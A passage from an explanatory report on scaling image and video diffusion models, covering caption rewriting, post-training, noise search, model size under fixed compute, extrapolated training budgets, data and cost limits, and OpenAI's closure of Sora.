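A lower loss could simply mean that the task had become easier, so Chen and colleagues also tested generated images. Going from the shortest structured captions, of about 450 tokens, to the longest, of about 1,370, raised the score on GenEval 2 from 46.8 to 57.7. Users don't write prompts like these, so a language model has to expand their requests. The researchers then applied the method to Qwen-Image, which has 20 billion parameters:

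| System | GenEval 2 | CoReBench |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen-Image, no prompt rewriting | 33.8 | 58.9 |
| Newer Qwen-Image, official rewriter | 52.8 | 74.7 |
| Retrained with prose captions | 56.2 | 76.1 |
| Retrained with structured captions | 72.5 | 85.2 |

The last two rows are the controlled comparison, since both systems had the same images, training stages and compute budgets. Structured captions added 16 points on GenEval 2, while the extra training with prose captions added about 3. (CoReBench tests composition and reasoning.)

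Part of the improvement comes from using a larger language model alongside the image generator. With the image generator fixed, replacing a language model of 0.8 billion parameters with one of 397 billion raised the GenEval++ score from 46.4 to 86.8 percent. Tong and colleagues found a smaller effect when they enlarged the prompt-encoding language model from 1.5 billion to 7 billion parameters, which raised the GenEval score from 53.2 to 55.5 percent with a 5.5-billion-parameter image network.

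### Post-training and distillation

Post-training adjusts a pretrained model and takes far less compute than pretraining. *Z-Image* (2025), Alibaba's paper on a 6-billion-parameter image generator, reports that post-training took 24,000 of the project's 314,000 GPU-hours.

The simplest kind, supervised fine-tuning, continues training on a small set of selected images. Tong and colleagues used 60,000. In one set of their comparisons, fine-tuning raised the lowest GenEval score among models with the new autoencoder from 49.5 to 79.4 percent, and the highest score among models with FLUX's autoencoder from 39.6 to 78.2 percent. A set this small can hardly teach a network to draw, so fine-tuning probably helped the models use what they had already learned, or made their pictures more like the simple scenes in the test.

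Preference tuning trains a model on judgements of images instead of examples to imitate. Direct preference optimisation uses pairs of images labelled with the one people preferred. In reinforcement learning, the model generates several images for a prompt, a scoring program rates them, and training makes the better-rated ones more likely. Alibaba used both methods on Z-Image, one after the other. The gains can be uneven, as in Stable Diffusion 3, where preference tuning improved counting but made the placement of objects worse.

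Distillation trains a student model to produce in a few sampling steps what its teacher produces in many. Z-Image-Turbo, the distilled version of Z-Image, needs eight steps. It scores close to the original on GenEval (0.82 against 0.84) and somewhat lower on DPG-Bench, a test with long prompts (84.9 against 88.1). Its pictures are also less varied, with a diversity score of 0.139 against 0.194. Turbo was also trained with reinforcement learning, so distillation may not account for all of these differences. *MeanFlowNFT* (2026) reports that applying reinforcement learning after distillation improved the quality of few-step versions of Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium and the small Wan 2.1 model.

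### Searching for a better starting noise

A trained model can also use more compute each time it generates an image. The obvious way is to take more denoising steps, but quality usually flattens after a few dozen because the extra steps follow the denoising path more accurately without correcting the network's own errors.

In *Inference-Time Scaling for Diffusion Models beyond Scaling Denoising Steps*, Ma, Tong and colleagues (2025) used compute to search for better starting noise instead of adding denoising steps. With a deterministic sampler, each noise pattern produces exactly one image, and some patterns produce better images than others. Random search generates images from many patterns, scores them and keeps the best.

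The table shows results for FLUX.1 dev with about 96 candidates per prompt. ImageReward is a scoring model trained on people's ratings. A separate language model, not used in the search, graded the chosen images out of 100.

| Scorer used in the search | Aesthetic score | CLIP score | ImageReward | Separate grade |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5.79 | 0.71 | 0.97 | 84.3 |
| Aesthetic | 6.38 | 0.69 | 0.99 | 86.0 |
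| CLIP | 5.68 | 0.82 | 1.22 | 86.2 |
| ImageReward | 5.81 | 0.74 | 1.58 | 87.1 |
| All three | 6.06 | 0.77 | 1.41 | 88.2 |

Search can overfit the scorer, which Ma and colleagues call verifier hacking. Searching for attractive images made them match their prompts less well, and searching for a high CLIP score made the images less attractive. On ImageNet, picking the images that a classifier recognised most confidently reduced variety. *Inference-time Scaling of Diffusion Models through Classical Search* (2025) warns that searched images could act as adversarial examples, which get high scores by exploiting a scorer's weaknesses. The separate grade is therefore the best evidence in the table, and it rose by only about 4 points with nearly a hundred times the compute.

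The same caution applies to a test with SDXL, because PickScore, another estimate of human preference, was one of the scorers that guided the search. Preference tuning raised SDXL's PickScore from 22.39 to 22.54, and adding search raised it to 23.54.

Scoring candidates also takes compute, because the program normally has to decode each one into pixels first. Bucciarelli, Turri and colleagues (2026), in *Tiny Inference-Time Scaling with Latent Verifiers*, scored the generator's internal activations instead. This cut the combined time for generation and scoring by 63 percent. When the total time was kept the same, it improved the GenEval score by 2.7 percent.

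For video, every extra candidate takes much longer to generate, and *Test-Time Scaling for Video Diffusion Models via Diagnosis-Guided Candidate Recycling* (2026) notes that a good scorer is harder to build because judgements of video are subjective. *LatSearch* (2026) reports a 3.35 percent improvement on the VBench-2.0 benchmark for 2.13 times the computation. *Early Failure Detection and Intervention in Video Diffusion Models* (2026) describes a method that needs less computation. It monitors a single video as it forms and intervenes only if the video seems to be going wrong, which added 17 to 20 percent to the generation time.

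Revising the prompt after seeing the result also brings little further improvement after about four rounds. Chen and colleagues had a language model inspect each image and rewrite the structured prompt. Raising the limit from one round to four increased the system's net preference over a simpler baseline from 42 to 54 percent, as judged by another model. Raising it to eight increased the net preference only to 54.7 percent.

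### Small U-Nets with a fixed sampling budget

*Bigger is not Always Better* (Mei, Tu and colleagues, 2024) found that a smaller model can be the better choice when compute per image is fixed. The researchers trained text-to-image models of 39 million to 5 billion parameters on about 600 million images. All were U-Nets, mostly narrower or wider versions of the network in Stable Diffusion 1.5, and the researchers limit their claims to that family.

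With 50 sampling steps each, larger models did better, with FID falling from 23.8 at 223 million parameters to 20.1 at 5 billion. When every model instead had the same small compute budget per image, equal to three steps of the 866-million-parameter model, an 83-million-parameter model had the best FID.

This is largely because that budget allows about 23 steps of the 83-million-parameter model, three of the 866-million one and less than one of the 5-billion one. A large model can't produce images as good as its training makes possible in so few steps. With more compute, larger models again produced better detail. In a separate test on enlarging low-resolution photographs, small models never matched large ones, however long they trained.

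Distillation changes how small and large models compare, because a large model may then need only a few sampling steps. Mei and colleagues distilled their models to four steps, which made generation about five times faster across the sizes they tested. Small models still did well when the sampling compute budget was very small.

### Six billion parameters against twenty

Alibaba compared Z-Image with larger open models on the same benchmarks, which is a good test of whether small models have caught up. The last row shows how accurately each model spells English words.

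| Test | Z-Image (6 billion) | FLUX.1 dev (12 billion) | Qwen-Image (20 billion) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GenEval | 0.84 | 0.66 | 0.87 |
| GenEval, counting | 0.78 | 0.74 | 0.89 |
| GenEval, position | 0.62 | 0.22 | 0.76 |
| DPG-Bench | 88.1 | 83.8 | 88.3 |
| OneIG, English | 0.546 | 0.434 | 0.539 |
| OneIG, reasoning | 0.280 | 0.253 | 0.306 |
| CVTG-2K, word accuracy | 0.867 | 0.497 | 0.829 |

Z-Image beats the older FLUX model on every row and is close to Qwen-Image overall, but behind it on counting, position and reasoning. Alibaba also compared Z-Image with the 32-billion-parameter FLUX.2 dev on 222 samples. Evaluators preferred Z-Image in 46 percent of cases and FLUX.2 in 13 percent, with the rest tied.

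A smaller model has caught up with larger ones on these tests, but Alibaba acknowledges that the model's size limits its world knowledge and complex reasoning. Alibaba adds a separate vision-language model to expand prompts, which provides some of the missing capacity.

A small model can also have a large training run. If the chips ran at 40 percent of their peak speed, Z-Image's pretraining took roughly 4 × 10²³ FLOPs. By the $6ND$ rule, that is enough for about 1,900 tokens per parameter, far above the ABRA study's optimum of about 200. Extrapolating ABRA's law to that much compute gives an optimal size of about 15 billion parameters. Alibaba seems to have accepted a slightly higher loss to get a model that needs less compute to run.

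A parameter count can also understate how much computation a model needs. *DiT-Air*, by Chen, Qian and colleagues, reused the same weights in several layers and cut a model's size by 66 percent with little loss of performance. This saves memory, but the network still has to run every layer.

### What the same improvements do for larger models

If a new 6-billion-parameter model matches an old 20-billion-parameter one, the recipe has improved. To find out whether size still helps, someone has to train a 20-billion-parameter model with the new recipe.

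Feature alignment increased the benefit of a larger model, at least over a modest range of sizes and after 400,000 training steps. In Yu and colleagues' results, going from 130 to 675 million parameters reduced FID by a factor of 1.9 without alignment and 3.1 with it.

Tong and colleagues compared a representation autoencoder with FLUX's autoencoder, using diffusion transformers of 0.5, 2.4, 5.5 and 9.8 billion parameters. The representation autoencoder did better at every size, and after fine-tuning its lead grew with model size. They also tested search, keeping the best 4 of 32 images, which raised GenEval from 53.2 to 64.3 percent with the smaller of their two language models and from 55.5 to 67.8 percent with the larger.

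Some improvements mainly help small models. Adding a wide output layer raised GenEval by 11.2 points at 0.5 billion parameters, but most of that gain disappeared at 2.4 billion. The small network was barely wide enough for tokens of 1,152 numbers, while the larger ones had width to spare. A fix like this narrows the gap between small and large models, because the larger model gains little from it.

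Making a model larger can also improve it very little when the versions share the same training recipe. In Alibaba's comparison, SANA-1.5 scored 0.327 on OneIG with 1.6 billion parameters and 0.334 with 4.8 billion. Both versions could barely write text in images, which is one of the test's five parts.

Tong and colleagues also saw their scores level off beyond about 6 billion parameters. They suggest that larger models need better and more varied data. But the models were severely undertrained. Each run processed about 61 million images, or 16 billion tokens, which gives the 9.8-billion-parameter model only 1.6 tokens per parameter. The best ratio under the image scaling laws is roughly 80 to 200, so too little training could explain the plateau even if size still helps.

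## What the next hundredfold increase in compute would need

The higher of those two ratios, 200 image tokens per parameter, also gives a rough plan for much larger runs. Putting $D=200N$ into $C=6ND$ gives

$$C=1200\,N^2,\qquad N=\sqrt{C/1200}$$

A hundredfold increase in compute therefore allows for a model ten times larger, trained on ten times as many tokens. The table is based on 1,024 tokens per image, the number for 512 by 512 pixels.

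| Compute (FLOPs) | Parameters | Image tokens | Images, including repeats | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10²² | 2.9 billion | 0.58 trillion | 0.56 billion | Top of the measured range |
| 10²⁴ | 29 billion | 5.8 trillion | 5.6 billion | Extrapolated 100-fold |
| 10²⁶ | 290 billion | 58 trillion | 56 billion | Extrapolated 10,000-fold |

Even the model in the first row is somewhat larger than any that Chickering and colleagues trained. Under their own fuller count of compute, the best model for 10²⁴ FLOPs would have closer to 23 billion parameters. For 10²⁶ FLOPs, the image formula from Ge and colleagues gives about 540 billion active parameters and 31 trillion tokens. Extrapolated this far, the two laws differ by nearly a factor of two on both model size and data.

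### Where current models stand

Few developers publish their training compute, so most of these figures are estimates from other numbers they have released.

| Model | Active parameters | Training compute (FLOPs) | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| ABRA, largest | 1.97 billion | 9 × 10²¹ | $6ND$ |
| Stable Diffusion 3, largest, 256-pixel stage | 8 billion | 5 × 10²² | Published |
| Z-Image, pretraining | 6 billion | 4 × 10²³ | Chip-hours, at 40 percent of peak speed |
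| MAGI-2 | 28 billion | 6.7 × 10²³ | $6ND$, without attention between tokens |
| Movie Gen | 30 billion | 1–3 × 10²⁴ | Batch sizes and clip lengths |

The largest of these runs used around 10²⁴ FLOPs (the middle row of the first table), so a hundredfold increase would take them to roughly 10²⁶. Larger undisclosed runs may exist.

*MAGI-2* describes a model with 28 billion active parameters trained on 4 trillion tokens, or about 140 tokens per active parameter, which is between the ratios from the two image laws. Under the video formula from Ge and colleagues, the best use of the same compute would be a larger network with about 51 billion active parameters, trained on only 2.2 trillion tokens. By that formula, Sand.ai's choice raises the total loss by less than 0.1 percent, and the smaller active network takes less compute to run. These estimates are a long extrapolation from 180p clips,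 and some of the 4 trillion tokens may be audio.

An H100 chip running at 40 percent of its peak speed performs about 4 × 10¹⁴ operations per second. At that rate, MAGI-2's training would take roughly 470,000 chip-hours and cost about $940,000, assuming a rental price of $2 per chip-hour. A run with a hundred times the compute would cost about $94 million. Attention over long clips could multiply both costs, and neither includes failed runs, experiments, data or staff.

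A large technology company could afford that, but a start-up might not. Sand.ai raised just over 100 million dollars in two funding rounds within three months, according to the Chinese business news outlet 第一财经's *宿华、王慧文注资，视频生成赛道再迎资本加码* (2026). A single run on that scale would use nearly all of the money.

### Enough images, with repetition

Samir Gadre and colleagues built DataComp-1B, the source of ABRA's training images, by selecting about 1.4 billion image-text pairs from a pool of 12.8 billion found on the web. Training on the 5.6 billion images in the 10²⁴ row would take four passes through the selected pairs. Training on the 56 billion in the 10²⁶ row would take 40 passes, or more than four through the unfiltered pool.

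Four passes over the training data should do little harm, since ABRA's largest run made nearly eight and Valeo's driving model lost little from about 200. But a model with 290 billion parameters would have over 2,000 times as many as Valeo's, and so more capacity to memorise its training images. Forty passes at that size might still work, though the published experiments are too small to show whether they would.

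Higher resolution reduces the number of images needed, because each one supplies more tokens. At 768 pixels, ABRA's estimated best ratio of 247 tokens per parameter implies about 2.8 billion images at 10²⁴ FLOPs, half as many as at 512 pixels. But many web images are too small to use at 768 pixels, so the supply shrinks too.

Filtering makes the shortage worse. Gadre and colleagues kept about one image-text pair in nine, and Amazon's researchers kept one image in four. A laboratory training for 40 passes over its data might do better to relax its filters and repeat the best images less often. Web captions are often poor, so a laboratory can also improve a caption instead of discarding the image. Chickering and colleagues trained on a mixture of detailed, medium, sparse and original captions.

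Synthetic images can add to the supply of training data, as in Tong and colleagues' experiment with FLUX.1 schnell, but they share their generator's weaknesses. If the generator gets reflections wrong, training on more of its images will not teach a new model how mirrors work. Physics simulators avoid this problem, but they can simulate only a small part of what people film.

### Millions of hours of video

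Growing MAGI-2's model and data tenfold each would require 40 trillion training tokens. The hours of footage needed would depend heavily on resolution. With the compression Ge and colleagues use, a five-second clip has about 5,000 tokens at 180p and 75,600 at 720p. If all the tokens came from video, the run would need about 11 million hours of footage at 180p or 740,000 at 720p.

Far more footage than that exists. YouTube has long said that its users upload more than 500 hours of video every minute, or 720,000 hours a day. The 720p requirement is about one day of uploads, and the 180p requirement about two weeks.

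Much of this footage would be of little use for training a generator because it is static, duplicated or badly compressed. If only one hour in a hundred were usable, the 180p requirement would rise to about four years of uploads and the 720p requirement to between three and four months. This rate is only illustrative, but it suggests that usable, well-captioned footage would probably run out before raw footage.

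Permission to use training data may be a tighter limit than the quantity of data. In December 2025 Disney agreed to license more than 200 characters for use in Sora. The day before announcing the deal, it sent Google a cease-and-desist letter alleging copyright infringement "on a massive scale", Jin and Toonkel (2026) reported in the Wall Street Journal article *The Sudden Fall of OpenAI’s Most Hyped Product Since ChatGPT*. *OpenAI Exits Video Generation*, a DeepLearning.AI article, adds that OpenAI would have trained its models on Disney footage. Jin and Toonkel do not mention this, so the deal is weak evidence that studios will sell training data. Together, the deal and the letter do show that a studio may license its characters to one developer while threatening another.

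Developers also have unequal access to video. Google owns YouTube and ByteDance owns TikTok, while a small company has to buy footage or collect what it can. Sand.ai's founder, Cao Yue, told 第一财经 that the gap in data and compute between Chinese and American language-model developers does not exist between the two countries' video developers. Cao was raising money at the time and so had an interest in making that claim.

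### What a second of video costs

Prices have fallen quickly. Google cut Veo 3 from 75 to 40 cents per second of video with sound, and Veo 3 Fast from 40 to 15 cents, according to Neowin's *Google Veo 3 and Veo 3 Fast models get a price cut*. In November 2026, Google introduced a model at 7 cents per second for 720p video, as AiSeek's *Gemini Omni 1.2 Flash extends video generation to 15 seconds* (2026) reports. That was 30 percent less than its predecessor's price. At the new price, a 15-second clip costs $1.05, compared with $11.25 at Veo 3's first price. The models differ, so not all of the drop is a saving on equivalent video.

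A price also need not cover the cost. For a rough estimate of the cost, take a model with 28 billion active parameters generating a five-second 720p clip of 75,600 tokens. With 50 sampling steps and two passes per step for guidance, multiplication by the weights takes

$$2\times(2.8\times10^{10})\times75{,}600\times100\approx4.2\times10^{17}\ \text{FLOPs}$$

At the speed and rental price assumed above, that is about 12 cents per second of finished video, not counting attention. Distilling the model to eight single-pass steps would reduce this to about 1 cent.

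A model with ten times as many active parameters would cost ten times as much to run, or more than a dollar per second without distillation. The next hundredfold increase in training compute therefore needs customers who will pay for a larger model, or distillation that preserves most of its advantage. Otherwise a developer might reasonably use the extra compute to train a smaller model for longer, even though its loss would be slightly higher.

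Sora shows how hard it can be to recover these costs from consumers. The app lost about a million dollars a day, according to a person who spoke to Jin and Toonkel, and its users fell from a peak of about a million to fewer than 500,000. If the daily loss stayed the same as users left, it came to at least 2 dollars for each remaining user. Within about three months, the losses would have matched the estimated cost of a training run a hundred times the size of MAGI-2's.

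AI Magazine's *Why is OpenAI Scrapping its AI Video Platform Sora?* reports that Sensor Tower, a market research company, estimated Sora's net in-app revenue at 1.4 million dollars worldwide, against 1.9 billion for ChatGPT over the same period. Sora's in-app revenue covered less than two days of the reported losses, but it understates what Sora earned, because most of its revenue came through paid ChatGPT plans that included it.

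### Why OpenAI closed Sora

OpenAI announced on 24 March 2026 that it would discontinue Sora. The website and app closed on 26 April, and OpenAI's *What to know about the Sora discontinuation* gives 24 September as the end of developer access. The company had been preparing to train another video model to generate clips inside ChatGPT. According to Jin and Toonkel, it cancelled that run after working out the cost.

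OpenAI publicly attributed the closure of Sora to its priorities. A spokesperson cited the company's focus and growing demand for compute in a statement to CBS News (*OpenAI pulls the plug on its Sora AI video app*). Boing Boing's *OpenAI pulls plug on Sora after realizing it built a money incinerator* quotes Sam Altman, the chief executive, on the need to "concentrate our compute and our product capacity" on automated researchers and companies.

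Accounts from inside the company fit that explanation. An internal dashboard showed OpenAI's researchers how chips were divided among teams, and some were surprised by how many Sora received, since it earned little and did not improve the language models. Palazzolo and Efrati reported in *OpenAI CEO Shifts Responsibilities, Preps ‘Spud’ AI Model* that employees had complained that the app was a drag on computing resources. OpenAI was then about to finish Spud, its next major language model, and wanted chips for the coding and business products that would run on it.

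None of these accounts gives a technical limit as a reason. Only six months earlier, OpenAI wrote in *Sora 2 is here* (2025) that simple behaviours such as object permanence had emerged as it increased pretraining compute. It also kept the Sora team working on world simulation for robotics, according to Axios' *OpenAI to discontinue Sora video app* (2026). There is no reported evidence that disappointing small test runs influenced the decision, though they could have done so without becoming public.

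Technical efficiency still affects such a decision. Under the image formula from Ge and colleagues, halving the reducible loss takes about 71 times more compute. If it took only five times more, another video model might have looked like a better use of OpenAI's chips. Even a developer who expects scaling to work as forecast can decide that the improvement is worth less than what the chips would earn elsewhere.

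A decision to stop looks much like a technical plateau from outside. *OpenAI Exits Video Generation* notes that when OpenAI announced the closure, Sora 2 Pro ranked 19th on Artificial Analysis' text-to-video leaderboard, behind models from ByteDance, Kling, xAI and Google. A chart of OpenAI's video models alone would now be flat because the company cancelled the run that would have added the next data point.

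Training records would help distinguish the possible causes. If usable data were running out, loss on the training clips would keep falling while loss on unseen clips stalled, and adding new footage would lower the loss on unseen clips again. If the limit were technical, it would remain after the developer added new data and compute and retuned the model. If the developer cancelled the run, there would be no measurements to test for either cause.

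### Companies that kept investing

ByteDance's Seedance 2.5, released in July 2026, can generate clips of up to 30 seconds in one pass, up from 15, according to ByteDance Seed's *One-take Creation, Flexible Referencing* (2026). With full attention and the same compression, doubling the length quadruples the number of token pairs. Nangia (2026) announced in *Gemini Omni 1.2 Flash* that Google had raised its own limit to 15 seconds and cut the price. Black Forest Labs added a draft mode to FLUX 3 Video that previews a clip at a fraction of the cost, so users can pay for full quality only when they like the preview.

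These releases show that other companies expected further spending on video to pay off. They are weaker evidence about scaling, since better compression, sparse attention or distillation can produce longer clips and lower prices without a larger training run. Sand.ai's releases are clearer evidence because the company published the growth in both parameters and data between its August and November models.

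Investors' willingness to fund such growth has varied for reasons largely unrelated to loss curves. Cao told 第一财经 that funding dried up in 2025 because no video company had shown verifiable revenue at scale and developers disagreed about which technical approach would win. In 2026 several companies disclosed financial results, which gave investors a basis for valuing others. CITIC Securities forecast a market of about $45 billion in 2030 across professional content, advertising, short dramas and film.

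Cao also argued that diffusion transformers cannot keep a space consistent from one shot to the next, and that autoregressive models, which generate a video in order, handle long sequences better. Sand.ai has committed to the autoregressive approach, so this is partly an argument for its own products. The two approaches also overlap. LongLive-2.0, for example, generates video in successive chunks by removing noise from each one. If Cao is right, larger diffusion transformers that denoise a whole clip at once would still fail to keep spaces consistent, and generating the video in order would help more than adding compute.

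Sora may return through a new company founded by Bill Peebles, who led Sora's development, with the film executive Jeffrey Katzenberg and Sujay Jaswa, a former finance chief of Dropbox. The company plans to train its own video models, according to The Information's *Jeffrey Katzenberg Teams Up with Former OpenAI Sora Head*. In October 2026 OpenAI was discussing letting the company adapt and sell Sora in exchange for shares, as 智东西's *OpenAI弃子变棋子，Sora借初创公司复活* (2026) reported. They had not settled whether the company would receive the model's weights.
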